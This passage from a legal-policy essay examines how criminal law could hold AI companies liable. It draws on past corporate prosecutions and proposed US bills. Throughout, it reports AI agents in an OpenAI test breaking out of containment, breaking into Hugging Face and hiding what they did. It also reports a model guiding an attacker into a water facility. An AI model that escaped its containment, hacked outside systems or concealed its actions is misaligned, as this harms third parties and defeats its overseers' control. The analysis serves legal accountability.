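He supports this with the "extended mind" thesis, the philosophical view that a person's mind can include tools such as a notebook or calculator. The Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes him as writing that the law must sometimes treat companies "as if they 'know' information stored on their servers". On that view, the company in the ambulance example knew both facts because its computers held the engineer's report and the test schedule.

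Diamantis also makes the practical argument that if a company is liable for what employees do but not for what software does, it has a reason to replace employees with software before the software is safe. He is right that this encourages automation, though he may overstate how much. Companies still face civil claims over their software, and most automate to save wages, regardless of the criminal law.

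His *Employed Algorithms* (2022) goes further and proposes treating some algorithms as employees when deciding liability. This would give legal force to Ohm's substitution of "OpenAI employee" for "AI agent". About 700 employees who spent days breaking into another company and hiding what they were doing would look like part of a deliberate campaign. But jurors would also want to know what the company's leaders did. If the 700 had disobeyed instructions and management had stopped them as soon as it found out, many people would blame the employees more than the company. Under the federal rule the company would still be guilty, as in *Hilton*, a result that critics of the rule already think unfair.

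### Slabe's objections

Slabe calls the proposal elegant but gives three reasons for preferring a new offence based on a company's failure to prevent harm.

His first objection is that *respondeat superior* ignores precautions. If an AI system's conduct counts as the company's, a developer that spent millions on containment is in the same position as one that spent nothing. Diamantis has a partial answer, because his test of control and benefit determines only whether the company acted. He treats fault as a separate question and wants courts to judge it by something better than the present rule. But if Congress merely added AI systems to the list of employees, the objection would be correct.

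Slabe's second objection is that a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard to prove. Diamantis needs such a pattern to infer the company's state of mind, because an AI system has none. METR's investigation showed how complicated and expensive it can be to reconstruct what thousands of agents did. The objection is strongest when something has gone wrong only once. A single break-in by a new model shows little about the company that ran it, while a lender's algorithm makes thousands of decisions that can be compared. California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times would be a better starting point for establishing a pattern, though it suggests poor control rather than a wish to break into anything.

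Finally, Slabe points out that prosecutors would still have to fit an AI system's conduct into the elements of an existing crime. If an agent shut down a power station in an unforeseen way, its conduct might not fit any of those crimes. A new offence could avoid this problem by defining the harm directly. But the elements of existing crimes protect defendants, because companies can learn from them what they must not do. An offence defined by harm would have to provide that warning in some other way.

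### California's AB 316

California has dealt with part of the problem for civil cases. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under AB 316, a delivery company whose robot knocks down a pedestrian can no longer defend itself by arguing that the robot chose its own route. The company can still argue that the robot did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the pedestrian was partly to blame. The pedestrian must still prove everything his claim requires, such as negligence. The law does not treat the robot's conduct or reasoning as the company's own.

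A similar rule would do little in a prosecution. A company charged with intentional access only has to point out that the prosecution has not proved intent, and it can do this without pleading that its agents acted autonomously. Evidence that the agents chose the target themselves would be relevant to whether the company had that intent. Excluding this evidence would make it easier to convict a company that had no guilty mind, and would probably be unconstitutional for a serious offence.

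### When executives are personally liable

An executive is not normally guilty of a crime just because her company is. The prosecution must prove that she committed, ordered or helped with it. The main American exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which allows a court to convict an executive who neither took part in an offence nor knew about it.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a company in Buffalo bought medicines from manufacturers, put its own labels on them and shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the public could not protect itself from bad medicines, so the burden should fall on people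 with a responsible share in supplying them. The dissenters objected that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore one. Park said he had given the job of cleaning up to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but Park had known since the trouble in Philadelphia that his system for keeping warehouses clean was not working.

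An AI executive who kept relying on the same team for containment after several escapes would resemble Park. But no court could convict her on that basis for the Hugging Face break-in. The doctrine applies mainly to statutes that protect public health and safety, and the CFAA contains nothing like it. The doctrine also requires an underlying offence, and if nobody at the company intentionally accessed a computer, there was no violation for her to prevent.

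The penalties are usually light, which is part of the justification for convicting people without proof of a guilty mind. But in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers, a father and son, after salmonella from their farms made thousands of people ill. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated. One judge in the majority stressed that they had been negligent, but a dissenting judge thought a prison sentence required more than negligence.

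British statutes tend to require some personal fault. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, a director or manager is guilty of the company's offence if it happened with his consent or connivance, or because of his neglect. If an AI company testing hacking agents let them into a hospital's systems, a court could convict both the company and a director who had neglected his duty to supervise the tests.

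## What companies have been charged with when nobody intended the harm

When a product kills people and nobody at the company intended it, prosecutors can charge the company with causing the deaths or with lying about the danger. In the best-known American cases, they have mostly charged companies with lying. In a homicide case, prosecutors have to challenge design decisions that engineers often made years earlier, and the company can usually give a reason for each one. To prove deception, they need to show that an employee told a regulator or a customer something the employee knew was false.

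### The Ford Pinto trial

In August 1978 a van rear-ended a 1973 Ford Pinto near Goshen, Indiana. The car caught fire, and the fire killed three teenage girls, Judy, Lynn and Donna Ulrich. Ford had recalled the Pinto earlier that summer after criticism of its fuel system. A grand jury indicted the company on three counts of reckless homicide, relying on a 1977 state law that let prosecutors charge corporations, according to the Fulton County Post's *Landmark 1980 trial against Ford put Winamac in spotlight*.

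Ford had built the car four years before that law existed. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) recounts that Judge Harold Staffeldt limited the question of recklessness to whether Ford had pursued the recall too slowly in the 41 days before the crash, so jurors were not deciding whether Ford should have sold a car with that fuel tank. Staffeldt also refused to admit documents that the prosecutor considered crucial. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reported that he did so after saying in court that he had probably let in too much evidence already, and that an appeal court might overturn a conviction because of it.

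The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Jurors said later that they thought the company had been negligent, but that this was not enough for the offence. The maximum fine on conviction was $30,000.

The document most people associate with the Pinto would have been weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1973 Ford employees calculated for regulators that an $11 improvement to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million, while the deaths, injuries and fires it prevented were worth about $50 million. The calculation shows that Ford was willing to put a price on a life, which regulators also do. But it concerned rollovers in vehicles of every make, so it does not show what anybody at Ford knew about a Pinto hit from behind.

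### Toyota, General Motors and Cruise

Some Toyotas accelerated against the driver's wishes because a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself stuck. In 2009 a family of four died in a crash near San Diego after a mat held the pedal down. Toyota told the public that a recall had dealt with the "root cause", but it knew the recall had left out other models with the same weakness, and it was hiding the sticking pedals from its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

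In March 2014 federal prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property, with intent to defraud. The victims were customers who had bought cars after false assurances, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the assurances had killed anyone. The Justice Department's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014) set out the settlement, a deferred prosecution agreement under which Toyota paid $1.2 billion. In such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but postpone the case, usually for about three years, while the company pays a penalty and reforms. They drop the charge if the company keeps its promises.

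Prosecutors used fraud law partly because the safety statute was weak. The Lincoln Daily News reported that Congress added no criminal penalties to the statute until 2000, and that even then people expected cases to be hard to bring. Attorney General Eric Holder praised his prosecutors for being "appropriately creative".

The design and the deception are easier to tell apart in the General Motors case. The company had fitted millions of cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily, so a knock from the driver's knee could cut the power and disable the airbags. An engineer had approved the switch in 2002 although he knew it did not meet GM's specification. Prosecutors charged GM over its conduct from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014, not over that approval. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect during that period (*General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution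 Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* gives the dates). Federal rules gave carmakers five working days to report a safety defect, so GM's silence could itself be a crime.

Prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and a scheme to conceal material facts from NHTSA. GM forfeited $900 million, and the Justice Department deferred the case for three years. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the deaths at 124, a figure that came from GM's compensation programme. The criminal case did not depend on the number of deaths.

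Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, was charged over one crash report. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, failed to identify the collision correctly, and dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA, according to Claims Journal (2024). The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

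Prosecutors charged Cruise over its report to NHTSA about a car that had dragged a woman trapped underneath it, because people at the company who knew about the dragging had given the agency an incomplete account. They did not charge anyone over the car's software. Nobody at Cruise had told the car to drag her, and the engineers had presumably never imagined that someone could be trapped underneath.

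### Uber's test car

Uber made no comparable statement to a regulator, and Arizona prosecutors never charged it over the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom its self-driving test car killed in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, attributed the crash mainly to the car's human operator in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

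The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its mind about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its human operators to watch for exactly that. According to the NTSB, Uber had also:

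- switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, to avoid possible radar interference;
- made its software wait one second before braking hard, to reduce false alarms;
- cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, about five months before the crash;
- rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

Most of these decisions had an engineering or practical reason. A prosecutor could have argued that together they were grossly negligent, since each removed a protection that the others depended on. Volvo's simulations suggested that the car's standard braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

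*Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley) reports that the Yavapai County attorney decided whether to charge Uber because the prosecutor for the county where Herzberg died had a possible conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but, as Jones Day (2019) noted, did not explain why. It may have thought Uber's conduct fell short of gross negligence, or that the operator's inattention was the real cause of the death. Other companies can therefore learn almost nothing from the letter about which conduct would make them criminally liable.

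The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide but accepted a plea to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, while negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence. Vasquez therefore admitted a more blameworthy state of mind in exchange for a charge that did not mention the death.

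The driver was distracted, and would probably have had time to stop if she had been paying attention. But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that Uber had not done enough to address this. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she takes blame that might otherwise fall on the people who designed the system. A developer that leaves one tired engineer to watch thousands of agents overnight could be putting that engineer in the same position.

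### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had pushed their noses down. Boeing had changed the software so it could operate in more situations, and its employees had misled the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots needed. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the planes crashed because the pilots were unfamiliar with the changes.

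In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA so that the agency could not do its job. The case rested on the conduct of two employees, which was enough under the federal rule of attribution to make a company of Boeing's size guilty. Boeing admitted the facts in a deferred prosecution agreement.

Prosecutors had much less success against one of the two, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner, whom a jury acquitted of fraud in 2022. He had written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A person lies only if they know that what they say is false, so the case depended on what Forkner did after he learned the truth. Charges of deception are easier to prove than charges over a design, but prosecutors must still prove a particular person's intent, and an incriminating message may leave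 room for doubt.

#### How the case ended

The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* sets out the rest of the case. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. The department then gave up on a conviction, and in May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement, a promise not to prosecute in return for payments and reforms. Prosecutors usually make such a promise without filing a charge, but Boeing had already been charged, so they had to ask the judge to dismiss the charge.

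The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) required Boeing to pay $243.6 million in new penalties, in addition to the same amount it had already paid under the first agreement. Another $444.5 million went to the families, and Boeing had to spend $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes, counting from July 2024. The Fifth Circuit described the total as $1.1 billion in fines, along with remedial actions, but only about a fifth of that sum was a new fine.

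O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025, although he plainly disliked it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he criticised the department for letting Boeing choose its own compliance consultant when, a year earlier, it had insisted that the company needed an independent monitor. He called the claim that prosecutors might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the charge. But a judge may refuse a dismissal only in narrow circumstances, such as when the prosecutor acts in bad faith, and he found that none applied.

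Some of the families appealed and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement. It also held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had turned them away in 2023 because it was too early and was now doing so because it was too late. The court denied a rehearing in May.

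The choice of charge had affected the families from the start. The department negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting them because it believed they were not legally victims of the crime, which made some sense if the crime was deceiving the FAA. In 2022, O'Connor ruled that the deception had directly harmed the families and that they therefore had rights as victims, but the agreement was already in place.

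#### The argument over deferred prosecution

Critics say these agreements let large companies buy their way out of a conviction. Their best example is Boeing, which broke its first agreement and received a second that was in some ways more lenient. Prosecutors who make these agreements also tend not to charge individuals. When Judge William Pauley accepted Toyota's agreement, he said the case showed that corporate fraud can kill and urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the people responsible, according to the Associated Press (2014), but they charged no one at the company.

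The usual defence of reaching an agreement with a company instead of taking it to trial begins with Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing an investigation by shredding documents. The firm collapsed, and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Defenders say an agreement avoids punishing employees who did nothing wrong and produces compensation and reforms sooner than a trial would. In Boeing's case, the department also argued that it had obtained the largest fine the law allowed.

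Arthur Andersen's collapse may not show what a conviction would do to most companies. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. An auditor depends on its reputation for honesty and on a licence to practise, but a carmaker can survive a conviction if people still want its cars.

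Much of the criticism concerns the lack of outside scrutiny, which England partly addresses. Since 2014, English prosecutors have been able to defer charges against companies, but only if a judge finds that the agreement is in the interests of justice and its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The scheme covers economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, but not corporate manslaughter.

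### PG&E, which pleaded guilty to 84 deaths

The Camp Fire of November 2018 destroyed most of the town of Paradise, California. It started when a hook on a Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) power line broke and the line fell against its tower. In June 2020 the company's chief executive, Bill Johnson, pleaded guilty on its behalf in a Butte County court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, as reported in KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*. In California, involuntary manslaughter requires only criminal negligence.

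Several things made the charge easier to bring than it would have been against Uber or Ford. Prosecutors could name each victim and trace each death to a single metal hook. The hook was nearly a century old and had worn through from swinging in the wind, according to KPBS, and a competent inspection would have found the wear. State law also required PG&E to maintain and inspect its lines, so prosecutors did not need to persuade a jury that the company should have taken precautions nobody had required. In their summary of a grand jury's investigation, prosecutors accused the company of "a callous disregard" for residents' lives and property.

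Nor was there another person to blame. Ford could point to the van driver and Uber to Vasquez, but nobody had touched PG&E's hook.

The company also had unusual reasons to plead guilty. It was in bankruptcy and had to emerge by the end of June 2020 to join a state fund that would help pay for future wildfires. It was also a monopoly, so pleading guilty would not drive away its customers. The fine was about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed but a tiny fraction of the $13.5 billion the company had agreed to pay fire victims. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but did not.

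No jury heard the evidence, so PG&E's plea does not show that the manslaughter charges would have succeeded at trial. Prosecutors in Shasta County also charged the company with manslaughter over a 2020 fire that involved another power line and killed four people. PG&E fought that case, which ended in 2023 with the charges dismissed and a $50 million civil settlement.

### Why prosecutors charge deception

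The difficulty of proving a guilty mind about the harm is only one explanation for these results. The table suggests another.

| Company | Who decided | Charge | Mental state required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford (1980) | County prosecutor | Reckless homicide | Recklessness | Acquittal |
| Toyota (2014) | Federal | Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | Deferred prosecution, $1.2 billion |
| General Motors (2015) | Federal | Concealment from a regulator; wire fraud | Knowing and wilful concealment; intent to defraud | Deferred prosecution, $900 million |
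| Uber (2019) | County prosecutor | None | None | Operator convicted of endangerment |
| PG&E (2020) | County prosecutor | Involuntary manslaughter | Gross negligence | Guilty plea, about $3.5 million |
| Boeing (2021–2025) | Federal | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Intent to obstruct the FAA by deceit | Charge dismissed under a non-prosecution agreement |
| Cruise (2024) | Federal | False record | Intent to influence an investigation | Deferred prosecution, $500,000 |

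Federal prosecutors brought every deception case, while county prosecutors made the decision in every case where homicide charges were considered. This is partly because American law leaves most homicide cases to the states. Federal prosecutors can charge homicide only in special settings, such as on ships or federal land, so they could not have chosen manslaughter over fraud when somebody died in a Toyota on an ordinary road.

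It does not explain everything, because county prosecutors could have charged Toyota or GM over local deaths but left the cases to federal prosecutors. A small county office would have struggled against companies with far more money and lawyers. It would also have had little to gain financially, because state legislatures set homicide fines with human defendants in mind, while a federal court can base a fine on what a fraud earned or cost. Ford faced a fine of at most $30,000 over three deaths, while Toyota paid $1.2 billion over misleading statements.

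The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that federal prosecutors will charge a company over deaths if Congress has given them a homicide offence that does not require much of a guilty mind. An explosion on the drilling rig in 2010 killed 11 workers. A law from the steamboat era makes it a crime to cause a death on a vessel through misconduct or neglect, and ordinary negligence is enough. In 2012, BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts under that law, as well as to obstructing Congress, and agreed to pay $4 billion.

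### What the conviction statistics leave out

Convictions of organisations are rare in both the United States and the United Kingdom. US federal judges sentenced 4,946 organisations from 1992 to 2021, according to the US Sentencing Commission. The annual number peaked at 304 in 2000 and fell to 90 in 2021, when the same courts sentenced more than 57,000 people. It had risen only slightly by 2023. In the United Kingdom, lawyers had counted roughly 30 corporate manslaughter convictions by the early 2020s, most of them of small or medium-sized firms. The first firm convicted was Cotswold Geotechnical, which had only a handful of employees. A court fined it £385,000 in 2011 after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist.

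These figures don't measure how often companies commit crimes. The federal count includes none of the seven cases in the table. The companies with deferred or non-prosecution agreements were never sentenced, Ford was acquitted, and a state court sentenced PG&E for the Camp Fire. The figures also omit cases in which a prosecutor reviewed a death and decided not to bring charges, as happened in Arizona. No official body counts those cases.

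The missing cases also affect the comparison between deception and harm. If prosecutors bring only the strongest homicide cases and quietly drop the rest, such charges will look more likely to succeed than they are. The same is true of deception, since nobody outside the Justice Department knows how many misleading safety reports it has read without bringing charges. Seven famous cases show that prosecutors can bring these charges, but we can't tell from them how likely prosecutors are to do so.

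### What AI companies say about safety

OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face break-in look more like Uber's than PG&E's. Reducing a model's safeguards made the test more realistic, and sharing a package server among the agents was convenient. Nobody died, and OpenAI had no legal duty to contain its agents in a specific way, as a utility has to inspect its power lines. The company's statements may be easier to prosecute than those decisions. California has already accused it in a civil suit of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models. If somebody at the company knew such an assurance was false and used it to win business, a federal prosecutor could consider wire fraud without proving that anyone intended a break-in. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knowingly used a false assurance in this way.

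Such a case would need a statement specific enough to be false, such as "our staff watch every test as it happens" rather than "safety is our priority." A promise about future tests is fraudulent only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains money through a material lie can be guilty of wire fraud even without meaning to cause the victim a financial loss. The lie must still have mattered to the people who paid. A person who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may not care how its maker tests unreleased models, but a bank that gives the same company access to its systems probably does, and an investor might.

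AI developers also have fewer chances than carmakers to lie to a regulator. GM's silence was criminal because the company had a duty to speak, and Cruise was legally required to report its crash. California's law on advanced AI models requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks, but the penalties are civil.

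The risk of criminal charges grows once officials start investigating. OpenAI now has to answer a congressional investigation and subpoenas from several states, including a criminal subpoena from Florida that covers some of its public statements. Knowingly misstating a material fact to Congress in such an investigation is a federal crime. An employee who edited the logs before handing them over could give prosecutors the kind of case they tend to win, even if the original harm was an accident.

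Relying on deception charges may discourage companies from publishing detailed commitments, because a company that breaks its commitments is easier to prosecute than one that never made any. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise saying as little as the law permits. The charges also don't cover carelessness that a company is honest about. A developer that announced it would test hacking agents behind a weak barrier, and then did so, would not have deceived anyone, even if the agents went on to cause harm.

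## Bills that would make AI companies criminally liable

American prosecutors have few charges they can bring against a careless AI company unless the case involves a death or a lie. Several bills would change this by creating offences specific to AI. They differ most in what a prosecutor would have to prove about the company's state of mind.

None of these bills could make OpenAI guilty of the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The break-in is still a good test of each bill, since another company could make the same mistakes after the bill became law.

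Three prominent AI liability bills in Congress provide only for civil liability. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

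### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senator Hawley called OpenAI's test "reckless" in a letter reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 1 October 2026, the day after his hearing on rogue AI, he and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced a bill that would make such recklessness a crime. The bill might also cover ordinary carelessness.

The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report for a Taiwanese news service, summarises its two main rules, both of which carry criminal and civil liability:

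- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knows or should know that its agent is able to hack.

The rule for operators, in this summary, conflates two mental states, recklessness and knowledge. An AI agent can't be reckless in law, so "reckless" presumably describes the operator. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) supports that reading, reporting that Hawley wanted to make users liable for reckless deployment. If the final text required the operator to *know* that damage would follow, it would apply to hardly anyone who is not already guilty of hacking.

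The accounts also differ about developers. Roll Call reports that Hawley wanted to punish reckless design, but the "should have known" rule that 葉 describes is a negligence standard. Suppose a developer honestly believes that its new agent is too weak to break into anything, although any competent team would have tested it and found otherwise. The developer is not reckless, because it never saw the risk, but it could be guilty under the rule 葉 describes.

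The bill's wording on intent matters as much as these two points. The present act does not cover OpenAI because it requires intentional access. The bill would change that only if an operator or developer could be guilty without intending the agent to enter anyone's computer. The published summary suggests that this is the aim, since it links liability to the damage and to the missing safeguards.

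#### A repeat of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI both built the agents and ran them, so after a similar break-in a prosecutor could use either rule.

To convict the company as an operator, the prosecutor would have to prove that somebody there was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the agents would do damage outside the test. The best evidence would be an event like the alarm of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue. Proving a loss would be easy, because repair costs count. Under the federal rule of attribution, the employee who understood the risk would not have to be senior.

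The developer's offence would be easier to prove. A company running a test of hacking ability can hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, so the trial would be about safeguards. Tech Policy Press (2026) noted that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" some of them. The prosecution could use that statement, but the defence could reasonably answer that a developer can't measure what a model is able to do while the model is refusing to do it, and that the safeguard that mattered in this test was the closed network. The prosecution would reply that removing other protection made the network more important, and that the company had misconfigured it and then ignored a warning. The jury would decide whether the remaining safeguards were reasonable, and a conviction would be quite possible.

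The burden of proof could also decide a case, because the subject is technical and the company holds most of the evidence. If the lack of reasonable safeguards is an element of the offence, the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If reasonable safeguards are a defence, Congress could require the company to show that it had them.

Applying the bill to the tests that Irregular helped to run would also require a clear definition of an operator. If Irregular counted as the operator, prosecutors would have to charge Anthropic as a developer. Anthropic could say that it believed Claude had no internet access. That is a good defense against a charge of recklessness but a weaker one against a charge of negligence, since a competent team might have checked.

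#### When a criminal uses the agent

The developer's offence would probably matter more when a customer deliberately misuses an agent. At the hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an AI model that had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility and made more than 2,800 attempts to get in with guessed or stolen logins. The attacker in such a case is already guilty of hacking, and under the bill the model's developer could be guilty too if its safeguards were poor.

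The bill would make a developer criminally responsible for its customers' break-ins because it had been careless. Prosecutors would not need to show that it had wanted or even expected any particular break-in. That would be a large change, since an accomplice must normally want the crime to succeed, which is why Mexico's claim against the gun makers failed.

#### Prison for executives

In the headline of a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised that developers would have to put safety first "or Face Prison Time". Only people can go to prison, and 葉 reports that Murphy had senior executives in mind. Executives are usually liable only if they personally committed or helped with the offence. If "should have known" were enough for an individual as well as for a company, an executive could commit the offence by failing to ask what the company's agents could do.

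Congress has made ordinary negligence punishable by prison before, even when nobody was hurt. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a backhoe operator on a railway project in Alaska accidentally pierced an oil pipeline, and the oil ran into a river. Edward Hanousek, who supervised the project, was at home at the time. He was convicted of negligently discharging oil under the Clean Water Act, which did not require gross negligence, because he had not made sure that the workers protected the pipe. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction and his sentence, which included six months in prison.

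The comparison only partly helps the sponsors. Everybody on Hanousek's site knew that a backhoe could break a pipe, and covering the pipe was a well-understood precaution. How to contain thousands of agents that can find unknown software flaws is much less well understood, so a jury would have a less clear standard for judging an executive's conduct.

#### Enforcement and status

葉 also reports that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including over attempts and conspiracies. States do not normally prosecute federal crimes, so they would probably sue instead. Their involvement would still reduce the influence of federal officials such as Patel, who has said that the FBI's priority is people who deliberately build criminal models.

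Reports disagree about whether the senators had introduced the bill by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. The bill has not become law. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

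### The GUARD Act

Hawley's U.S. Senate bill on chatbots and children, the *GUARD Act* (2025), has advanced further. It would create two federal offences for making a chatbot publicly available. The first applies if the company knows, or recklessly disregards the fact, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or gives them certain sexual material. The second applies if the company knows, or recklessly disregards the fact, that the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out a killing or other imminent violence.

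The maximum fine is $250,000 per offence, with no prison term. Federal law classifies any crime without a prison term as an infraction, the lowest class, so the offence would be less serious in law than the sponsors' speeches suggest. The text does not define what counts as one offence. If it is releasing the chatbot, the maximum fine would be less than a large developer earns in an hour. If a court counted each child separately, the fines for a thousand children could reach $250 million.

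#### What the committee changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote both offences before approving the bill in April 2026. In the original sexual offence, it was enough that the chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Every chatbot poses some risk of that, so any developer who had thought about the problem might have been guilty. In the new version, the chatbot must actually do what the offence describes. The committee also removed the words "design" and "develop", so a company whose model runs inside somebody else's companion app is now less exposed to prosecution than the company offering the app.

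The original offence about violence covered chatbots that encouraged or promoted suicide or imminent violence by anybody. The new version protects only minors and applies only if the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces them. The maximum fine rose from $100,000.

The committee's amendment narrowed the chatbot behavior that can make a company guilty but did not change the required mental state, so "reckless disregard" is still enough.

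Even the narrower offence could be severe for a very large company. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations with minors in a year, and its safeguards against sexual content fail in one conversation in a million. That is about ten failures a year, and a company that has measured the rate can be practically certain they will happen. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the company *knows* its chatbot does what the statute prohibits, however good its safeguards are.

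This again raises the problem of statistical knowledge, and the bill has no defence for companies that took reasonable precautions. The company's best argument would be that the bill's wording describes what a chatbot generally does, not its rare failures. Judges might well accept this, since rejecting it would mean punishing the largest companies for their size.

#### Hugging Face and the Florida shooting

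The act would not apply to a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no minors and took place during an internal test. After the amendment, it also would not apply to a case like the Florida State University shooting, because Phoenix Ikner was 20. The original text had no age limit for violence, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that ChatGPT encouraged or promoted the attack, rather than only answering questions about a gun, and that OpenAI knew of this behaviour or recklessly disregarded it.

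#### Support and opposition

The committee approved the bill unanimously as parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The bill reached the Senate calendar in May with 19 co-sponsors from both parties. The law firm Covington noted after the committee vote that the bill was awaiting action by the full Senate. PYMNTS reported that Republican Blake Moore and Democrat Valerie Foushee had introduced an essentially identical bill in the House.

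When the sponsors announced the bill in 2025, Hawley complained that technology companies live by the motto "move fast and break things", and that the things they break are increasingly children (Roll Call, 2025). Richard Blumenthal, his main Democratic partner, praised the criminal penalties as a way to hold the companies accountable.

Much of the opposition concerns other parts of the bill, which would require companies to check the ages of people using AI companions and ban minors from them. Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age checks and blanket bans have already failed on social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These objections don't really apply to the two offences, which address documented harms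 and could become law without the age checks.

### Florida's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act

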